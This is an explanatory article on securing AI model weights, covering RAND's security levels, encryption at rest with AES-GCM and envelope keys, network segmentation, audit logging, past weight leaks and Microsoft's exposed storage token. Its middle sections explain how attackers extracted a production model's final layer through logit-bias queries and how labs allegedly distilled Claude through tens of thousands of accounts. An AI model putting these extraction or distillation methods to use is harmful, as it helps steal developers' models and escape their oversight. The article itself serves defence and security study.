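# Protecting AI model weights and training data from theft: encryption at rest, network segmentation and audit logging

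## What can be stolen, and by which routes

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the plan for combining them with an input) can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Theft here means copying, so nothing visibly goes missing from the developer's systems.

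Developers protect weights mainly with standard computer security controls. Encryption at rest keeps stored files unreadable to anyone who has the disk but not the key. Network segmentation divides an organisation's network into zones and allows only approved connections between them, so that few machines can reach the files. Audit logging records who did what to which file and when, and stores the record where that person cannot alter it.

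Our running example is a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB), and fits on a portable drive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, puts real frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabyte range too. A thief may not have to move all 2 TB, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy.

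### Weights and the other model assets

Stolen weights are valuable because they spare the thief nearly all the expense of developing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Reproducing such a model takes chips, data and engineering tricks, while a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which might be inferable from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

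A thief who takes a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an October 2026 explainer, reports that when developers publish a model's weights, users run it on their own hardware, where the developer can see little of what they do, and can strip out its safety constraints. A thief could run and modify a stolen model in the same way.

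Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The owner cannot count the copies that exist, and deleting one leaves the others intact. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it is pointless.

Attackers can steal a model's weights, its training data, its training code, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that give access to the rest. RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to defend. An engineer can memorise a description of the architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training code is hard to protect for much the same reason, since the people who work on it have to read it. Weights are far larger, and although software uses them constantly, few tasks require a person to read out the whole file. An organisation can therefore put them behind an interface that lets staff run the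 model but gives them no way to copy the weights.

Training data can be even larger than model weights. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB, five times the size of the example model. But developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. Credentials are tiny by comparison. A monitoring system has some chance of detecting a 2 TB transfer but almost none of detecting the theft of a forty-character key, which may be all an intruder needs to fetch the 2 TB later. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

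### Copying a model through its answers

In the research literature, "model extraction" and "model stealing" usually refer to query-based extraction. The attacker is a customer who sends prompts through the API, the interface outside programs use to access the model, and works backwards from the answers without ever accessing the weights file. There are two quite different versions of this attack.

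One version recovers actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models for the first time, and got one layer. Their method depends on how a language model ends its computation. The model condenses the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ to get a score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

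$$\text{logits}(p) = W \cdot g(p), \qquad W \text{ of size } l \times h, \quad h \ll l$$

The largest of Meta's LLaMA models has a width $h$ of 8,192 and a vocabulary size $l$ of 32,000. Each answer is a list of 32,000 scores, but all such lists lie in a space of only 8,192 dimensions. An attacker can collect more than $h$ of these lists from random prompts, stack them in a matrix $Q$ and factor it as $Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$ (the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find how many independent directions a set of data has). The number of singular values clearly above zero gives $h$. The product $U\Sigma$ gives $W \cdot G$, where $W$ is the final layer and $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, so the attacker recovers the final layer up to a linear transformation.

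No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned scores for every token, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, corrected for the bias, and repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary. They extracted the complete final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. For a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, for about $200, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

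This was a minor threat to the whole 2 TB. The final layer of the largest LLaMA model holds about 262 million of its 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, because the computation there is non-linear.

In the other version, distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, imitating its behaviour without taking its weights. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using false accounts to distil its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions. Lichtenberg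 (2026), writing in *Fortune*, treated them as allegations in a long-running dispute over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

Distilling a model through queries yields less than stealing its weights, because distilled models typically perform significantly worse than their teachers, as Brown and colleagues note in reviewing earlier experiments. Still, distillation needs no break-in, and it may be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a claim by researchers at Xint that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations, had let them move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces, the working a model produces on the way to an answer, are attractive training material, and Anthropic says that both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to extract them from Claude.

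Encryption at rest and segmentation do not stop distillation, because the server must hold the weights in usable form to answer a paying customer, and the network has to allow that customer's connection. Of the three controls, only logging helps, and the useful log is that of customers' queries, since nobody opens the weight file improperly. A single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request for data analysis. Anthropic says it recognised the distillation campaigns when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It then used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and saw the lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

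Distillation can also be hard to detect in query logs when the traffic is spread over many accounts. The labs bought access from resellers who used large pools of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

### The two known leaks

Whole weight files have also leaked. In 2024, RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in.

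In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that the files leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, and copies spread by torrent, a method in which each downloader also passes the file on to others.

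Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview transcript he posted (shawwn, 2023). The torrent was slow, so he looked through the pieces he already had and found a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. It delivered the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, and within about half an hour he was experimenting with them. He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About ninety minutes later he had a complete mirror running on a storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded from it.

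At two bytes per parameter, the four LLaMA models total roughly 236 gigabytes, less than an eighth of the example model's 2 TB. At the speed Presser got from Meta's link, downloading the example model would have taken about two and a half hours.

Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and sent takedown requests. One copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but that changed little. In June 2023, two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world, and asked what safeguards Meta had put in place to prevent it.

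The second, smaller leak came around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Testers were soon comparing it with GPT-4. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised (its numbers were rounded so that it could run on smaller machines) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace copies. Mistral seems not to have pursued the matter. Mensch joked that the uploader might at least credit the company, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that Mistral wanted the files taken down.

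Both files reportedly leaked through people who were allowed to hold a copy. The evidence is stronger for Mistral, whose chief executive said so, than for Meta, where it rests on Presser's inference from the link and from how Meta granted access. If these accounts are right, encryption and segmentation on the developer's side could not have prevented the leaks, because the developer had already sent readable weights outside its own network. A record of who received which link could at most identify the leaker afterwards.

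A short search of public reports up to November 2026 found no confirmed case, in 2025 or 2026, of anyone stealing a frontier developer's weights outright. That is weak evidence that none occurred, since copying leaves the original in place and a victim may prefer not to disclose the theft. The closest case found was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. In the second, on 24 October, they gained access to tens of thousands of files through an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' servers. UNN does not identify the models or establish that the intruders copied them.

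### From training cluster to inference server

A weight file begins in the memory of the training cluster, the group of machines that trains the model. The cluster saves a snapshot at intervals so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Ten snapshots of the example model take up 20 TB, and the later ones are nearly as good as the final model. The final version goes to a storage system and from there to the inference servers, the machines that process customers' requests. A popular model needs many groups of these servers, each with a full copy. Some developers also send copies to outside partners, as Meta and Mistral did.

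The controls act at different points along this path:

| Where the weights are | Encryption at rest | Network segmentation | Audit logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Covers saved snapshots, but not weights in working memory | Keeps office computers and the internet away from the cluster | Shows who started jobs and who read snapshots |
| Storage | Works fully, as long as the thief has no access to the key | Lets only listed machines request the file | Shows each read of the file and each use of the key |
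| Inference server | Does nothing for the copy in memory while the model runs | Confines the server, but must let customers' requests in and answers out | Shows access by staff and software; a separate log covers customers' queries |
| Outside recipient | Depends on the recipient | Stops at the developer's own network | Shows who received a copy, and usually nothing after that |

RAND points out that commercial developers can only isolate an inference server so far, because customers expect the model to be available online at all hours. In Brown and colleagues' theft scenario, an intruder has already broken into an inference server and found the weights unencrypted, and must now get them out over the network before anyone notices.

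## RAND's security levels for model weights

Whether these controls are good enough depends on who the thief is. Disk encryption and a firewall will stop most amateurs but not an intelligence agency that has bribed a system administrator. In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes and listed the minimum security a developer would probably need against each. These lists are the security levels SL1 to SL5, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

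| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption and a log of who opened the file |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Central storage on monitored servers, with strong disk encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them |
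| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, and confidential computing (protected memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read) |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks |

Employees and criminal gangs share a row because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The last row covers operations that RAND compares to a thousand people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, spending years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND makes weaker claims for the levels meant to stop stronger attackers. It says a system at SL1 can "likely" thwart amateurs, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations.

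### How RAND built the levels

The researchers relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments and six in the security industry. The other six were either independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers or specialists in insider threats. The researchers also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

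From this material they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get at the weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing, guessing or misusing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, including query-based extraction and distillation
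- reaching isolated networks, tapping lines or reading signals that equipment leaks
- getting physical access, by anything from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, blackmailing or planting people

RAND included most vectors because it found real attacks that had used them. It included some AI-specific vectors because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, and a few techniques used by states because several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Many of the attacks are cheap or mundane. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

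A strong defence against one group of attacks does not make up for a weak defence against another. If a developer encrypts the 2 TB file perfectly on its main server but a researcher keeps an unprotected copy elsewhere, a thief will take the copy, and spending more on the main server will not help. The LLaMA and Mistral files reportedly leaked in a similar way, through authorised holders.

The experts then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They revised the scores over several rounds and debated them in workshops. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. The operation only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights to count as a success. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some of the feedback was too qualitative to average, so RAND describes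 the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion.

RAND used the scores to help assign measures to levels. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes, so defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts to account for measures that depend on each other and for backup layers of defence.

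### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

A developer can reach SL1 largely by buying standard products. It stores the weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, whose data centres have guards. It encrypts them, both in storage and on untrusted networks, with keys of at least 128 bits. It also runs a commercial firewall and logs which account opened the weights and when. Beyond that, it trusts its employees to keep sensitive files on company systems.

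At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops. The developer encrypts them with at least 256-bit strength and keeps the keys in a key management system, which stores keys apart from the data and controls who may use them. Staff can reach the weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection into it. They confirm their identity with a physical security key for each interaction, or after a short gap such as 60 seconds. The developer records every interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. It also either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. RAND treats centralizing copies in this way as a precondition for many of the later controls, because the developer must know where copies are to protect them.

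SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks left at that level. An employee with permission to read the example model's file could copy all 2 TB of it. The log would show who did it, but probably too late to stop the theft.

### SL3: using the weights without being able to copy them

SL3 is meant to close that gap. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. The machines that hold the weights or the encryption keys are not shared with other organisations or used for less secure work. If the weights are in the cloud, they need a network reserved for sensitive data. Every device, including printers and thermostats, must prove its identity and meet the security rules before it can join the company network.

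The larger change is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weights file directly. RAND suggests several ways for them to keep working without that access.

Staff can use functions that the security team has reviewed. The function behind a public chatbot takes in text and returns tokens or their scores. For researchers who want to train the model further, RAND proposes two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The other takes gradients at that layer (numbers showing how a change there would affect the model's error) and returns the gradients for the input. Neither function returns weights. The review has to be careful because even a function that returns a single weight by its position would let someone copy the weights by calling it a trillion times. It is also unsafe to let engineers supply their own loss function, the formula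 that measures the model's error, and see the result, because they could easily use it to extract the weights.

Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out, though RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. As an example, RAND suggests a limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which for our 2 TB model means less than 20 gigabytes (GB). It also describes a server that takes in code freely but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying all the weights would take about 570 years.

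RAND's other, much looser example gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. The researchers could together take out 600 GB a year, thirty times the 1% limit. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will settle for a copy rounded to four bits per weight, which would be 500 GB for the example model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove that in ten months. The quotas are only illustrations, but a developer that adopted them without the overall limit would have a far weaker control than the 1% figure suggests.

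Researchers who need complete freedom can work on an isolated computer or network with no outside connections or working USB ports. Guards or other checks keep electronic devices from entering or leaving the room. People can still carry out what they remember or write down, but that is very little compared with 2 TB. The arrangement is expensive and hard to extend to many researchers.

Each full copy of the weights, for example for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. This will considerably inconvenience some researchers. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside them) gives users full access to the weights, so it is incompatible with all of these arrangements.

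Besides keeping records, monitoring software looks for jumps in outgoing traffic, unusually long connections and output that isn't readable text, while staff check samples by hand. The software examines each customer's queries for signs of distillation, and all customers' queries together to catch campaigns spread over many accounts, like those Anthropic reported. RAND also lists honeypots, such as a fake weight file that triggers an alert when anyone opens it, but many of its experts thought honeypots were ineffective.

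Finally, the developer needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. Testers examine the layers separately, and if either fails, the whole system is counted as failing. RAND raises the number of layers to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers probably have a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the makers have not yet discovered or fixed.

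### SL4 and SL5: hardware limits and isolation

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software at the critical points. The weights stay in a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with a few defined connections to the outside. Hardware caps the traffic on those connections, for instance through cables with limited capacity. The total allowed might be 5% of the weights' size per year, or 100 GB for the example model. That is more than the 1% in the SL3 example, but it covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers.

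Requests reach the model through specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code and can pass on little except requests to run or train the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. The protected hardware generates the encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and that code decrypts the weights, computes an answer and outputs only the answer. When RAND wrote its report in 2024, the confidential computing available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

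The monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate, otherwise disconnected network, so an intruder who takes over the main system cannot rewrite them. Any communication that doesn't match a known pattern raises an alert. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to notice a malicious one. The developer places software inside the protected setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage requirements.

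SL5 disconnects the weights from all outside networks, except where the model is serving users. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and it must leave on storage media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. RAND limits these transfers to a total of 50 GB a month. That is not very strict for the example model, since a four-bit copy could again be taken out in ten months. The reviewers provide more of the protection, along with the SL4 limit of about 8 GB a month, which still applies to continuous connections.

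Serving customers at SL5 is harder. RAND proposes a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that organisations use to guard their most important keys. The device would store the weights and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), with no way to output the weights. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, though Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

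### How many people should have access

The experts disagreed about how many people a developer should authorise to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Any authorised person might steal the file, and an outsider might hijack any authorised account. But a lab that locks out most of its researchers will improve its models more slowly.

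RAND argues that restricted interfaces remove much of the conflict between giving researchers access and preventing theft. Anyone who can read the whole weight file could take it, but a developer can let many more people call a few reviewed functions at little extra risk. RAND therefore sets separate limits at SL3 for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Everyone has to renew their access periodically.

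This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the dispute does not disappear.

The remaining risk lies in the quality of the interfaces and in the 20 people who can still make copies. For those people, RAND relies on approval by more than one person, and warns that this rule is worthless if one person can get around it with a "force submit" button or by some other route. At SL4, RAND also bars third parties from any access to the weights, which would have ruled out the arrangements behind both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

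Restricted interfaces work because weights are one large file that people rarely need to read. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which restricted interfaces cannot protect. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2.

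### The 2026 standard for SL3

RAND said in 2024 that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. That changed for SL3 on 25 August 2026, when RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, a framework of 262 security controls. The researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2024 version of SL3 had referred developers to another NIST document, SP 800-171, which covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

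The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and they are still meant to defend against organised criminals and insiders. RAND aimed for controls that a developer could introduce step by step within six to twelve months, though a developer starting with weak security could well take longer. By comparison, RAND expected in 2024 that parts of SL5 would take years.

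The standard is separate from RAND's broader *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published the same year. The guide covers security across a system's whole life, and its controls for weights include encrypting them and restricting access by role.

### The evidence behind the levels

There is good evidence that the attacks are real, since attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors. The evidence that a given list of measures will stop a given class of attacker is much weaker, and consists of expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 and SL5 lists are compromises between these views.

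The later work on techniques and know-how also relied on expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered ratings from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and combined them into scores. These ratings add to the earlier opinions but do not test them against events.

Nobody appears to have published breach rates by security level. Calculating them would require determining which developers meet which level, an assessment RAND calls difficult and even controversial. It would also require knowing about the breaches, but many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

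Feasibility scores describe single operations, so even accurate scores would not give the chance of a theft in a given year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

The nearest substitute for breach data is red-teaming, in which a developer hires people to attack its own systems. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so it can act as an insider. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and staff start inside the protected setup and look for ways to get data out.

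## Microsoft's exposed research storage: how encryption at rest works and when it does not help

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, encrypts everything its customers store, as RAND asks at every security level. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a public link that opened 38 TB of private files in a storage account belonging to Microsoft's AI researchers. Azure almost certainly kept those files encrypted on its disks but decrypted them for anyone who followed the link.

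### How encryption makes a file unreadable

Stored files are usually encrypted with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. AES takes a block of 16 bytes and a secret key and produces 16 bytes that look random. Anyone with the same key can reverse the process. AES-256, which meets RAND's requirement for SL2, uses a key of 256 bits (32 bytes), so there are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, far too many to try.

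A weight file is much longer than 16 bytes, so the software also needs a method for applying AES to long files. A common one is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified for NIST. GCM uses AES to produce a stream of random-looking bytes and combines that stream with the file:

$$C_i = P_i \oplus \text{AES}_K(N \,\|\, i)$$

Here $P_i$ is a 16-byte block of the file, $C_i$ is its encrypted form and $K$ is the key. The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR, which flips a bit of the file wherever the stream has a 1. The input to AES is a 12-byte number $N$, called a nonce, followed by a 4-byte counter $i$ that goes up by one with each block. To decrypt the file, the software produces the same stream and applies XOR again, which flips the same bits back.

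This hides the file but does not protect it from tampering. If an attacker who can write to the disk flips a bit of $C_i$, the same bit of the decrypted weights flips too. GCM therefore also computes a 16-byte tag from the encrypted data and the key. When the software decrypts the data, it recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the result differs from the stored tag. Encryption that includes such a check is called authenticated encryption.

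The tag can also cover information that is left unencrypted, as McGrew (2008) explains in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*. A developer could include the model's version and the position of each piece of the file. The software could then detect if an attacker swapped in a piece of an older version.

GCM's 4-byte counter runs out after about 4.3 billion blocks, so one operation can encrypt at most $2^{36} - 32$ bytes, just under 64 GiB (a GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes, slightly more than a gigabyte). McGrew gave a limit one byte higher, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) lists a reader's correction.

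The example model takes up 2 TB, so the software has to split it into at least 30 pieces. Much smaller pieces are more practical, because the software should hold back each decrypted piece until it has checked the tag. Splitting the model into pieces of 64 MiB (a MiB is $2^{20}$ bytes) produces about 29,800 of them. Each piece needs its own nonce and tag, but all the nonces and tags together add less than 1 MB to the file.

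If two pieces share a key and a nonce, GCM produces the same stream for both. A thief who has both encrypted pieces can XOR them, which cancels the stream and leaves the XOR of the original pieces. If a developer fine-tunes a public model and encrypts the public and private versions with the same key and nonces, a thief who copies both encrypted files could download the public model and use it to work out the private one without the key. A repeated nonce also reveals an internal value that makes it easy to forge tags under that key. Dworkin warns that repetition may destroy GCM's security almost entirely.

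Nonces can repeat by accident. A training cluster saves many snapshots, and a crash might reset the nonce counter. McGrew points out a similar danger when someone restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) to an earlier state. He recommends building each nonce from a fixed part, different for every machine that uses the key, and a counter that only goes up. The system should save the next counter value before it uses the current one.

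Using a new key for each snapshot is simpler and adds only 32 bytes. It also limits how much data each key encrypts, which a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) describes as good practice.

NIST is revising GCM. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed a wider version for larger amounts of data, with a 24-byte nonce and an 8-byte counter. With that longer counter, the new version could encrypt the whole example model in one operation, but as of June 2026 NIST had not yet written a draft.

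### Protecting the key

When a 2 TB file is encrypted with a 32-byte key, only the key has to be kept secret. If the key is on the same disk as the file, a thief who copies the disk gets both. Cloud services therefore use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a key-encryption key encrypts the data key. The key-encryption key stays inside a key management service, such as Azure Key Vault.

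Saving the example model and reading it back would work roughly like this:

1. The storage system generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the 29,800 pieces with it.
2. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts it with the key-encryption key and sends back the result.
3. The storage system saves the encrypted data key with the file and erases the readable one.
4. Later, an inference server asks for the weights, and the storage system checks that the server has permission to read them.
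5. The storage system sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The key service checks that the storage system may use the key-encryption key, then decrypts the data key and returns it.
6. The storage system decrypts the pieces, checks their tags and sends readable weights to the server.

Microsoft says this arrangement is faster than calling the key service for every operation, because the storage system can do most of the encryption and decryption with a data key it holds locally. The key-encryption key, which may decrypt many data keys, never has to leave the key service.

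For stronger protection, the key service can keep the key-encryption key in a hardware security module, the type of tamper-resistant device on which RAND modelled its SL5 device. Other computers can use the key through the module but cannot read it. An intruder who takes over the storage system can still use the module to unlock data keys during the break-in, but cannot steal the key that unlocks them all.

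Organisations periodically replace their keys, a process called rotation. With envelope encryption, this takes little work. According to Microsoft, when a customer rotates a key-encryption key, Azure re-encrypts the data keys with the new version and leaves the underlying data unchanged. For the example model, that means re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of 2 TB.

Rotating the outer key leaves the data key unchanged, so it doesn't help if an intruder already has the data key, perhaps from a storage server's memory. The developer then has to generate a new data key and re-encrypt all 2 TB everywhere the file is stored. The same applies if the outer key leaks and the intruder has an old copy of the encrypted data key, because the leaked key still decrypts it. Even full re-encryption protects only the copies the developer controls, so a thief who took the old encrypted file and its data key can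 still read it.

A developer can also make every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including forgotten copies, by destroying the key-encryption key. The developer must be sure that no other copy of the key exists. Microsoft tells customers to back up their keys, because losing a key means losing the data, but it warns that a backup restored to another vault keeps working after the customer disables the original. Disabling a key also cuts off every service that depends on it, and does not affect files that someone has already decrypted.

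### Disk, storage-service and client-side encryption

The same cipher can protect against quite different people, depending on where the system decrypts the data.

| Type of encryption | Where the data becomes readable | Who can read it | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | On the machine that uses the disk | Anyone who can open the file on the running machine | Someone who removes the disk |
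| Storage-service | Inside the cloud provider's storage service | Anyone whose request the service accepts | Someone who takes a disk from the data centre |
| Client-side | On the customer's own machine | Anyone who has both the file and the key | The storage provider, and anyone who has only a storage credential |

In Microsoft's example of the theft that encryption at rest is meant to prevent, someone mishandles a server's hard drive during maintenance, and an attacker removes it and connects it to another computer. Disk encryption and storage-service encryption both work well here, because the attacker gets only encrypted data. They can also protect readable data that reaches the disk by accident, such as when an operating system writes parts of its memory to a swap file or crash dump. On an inference server, those parts could include weights.

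With client-side encryption, the customer encrypts the file before uploading it and manages the keys. Azure supports this for some of its storage services, but Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features* recommends encryption by the service for most purposes. This is easier because the customer's programs do not have to handle keys.

Azure also lets customers control the key-encryption key while Azure encrypts and decrypts the data, according to Microsoft's *Data encryption models*. The customer can block all access to the data by disabling the key. Until then, Azure uses the key for every caller with permission to read the file, so this is still not client-side encryption.

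### 38 TB behind one link

The link Wiz found was in a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer. Microsoft's AI research division used the repository to share open-source code and models for image recognition, with instructions to download the models from an Azure address. That address contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives whoever holds it access to Azure storage. The person who creates the token chooses how much of the storage it opens, what its holder can do there and when it expires.

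According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this token opened the entire storage account. Besides the published models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and over 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The token also gave full control, so anyone with the link could read, overwrite and delete files.

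According to Wiz, someone added a token to the repository on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone replaced it with one valid until 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cut off access two days later, after a token had been in the repository for nearly three years. Wiz's timeline does not show when the private files arrived in the account, or whether the 2020 token gave as much access as the later one.

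Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the token was too permissive and that it had revoked the token on 24 June. It described the exposed data as backups of two former employees' workstations and their Teams messages with colleagues, but did not say how much data there was. It also said the mistake exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and Microsoft did not explain how it fits with the passwords Wiz found. Neither company reported finding secret model weights in the account.

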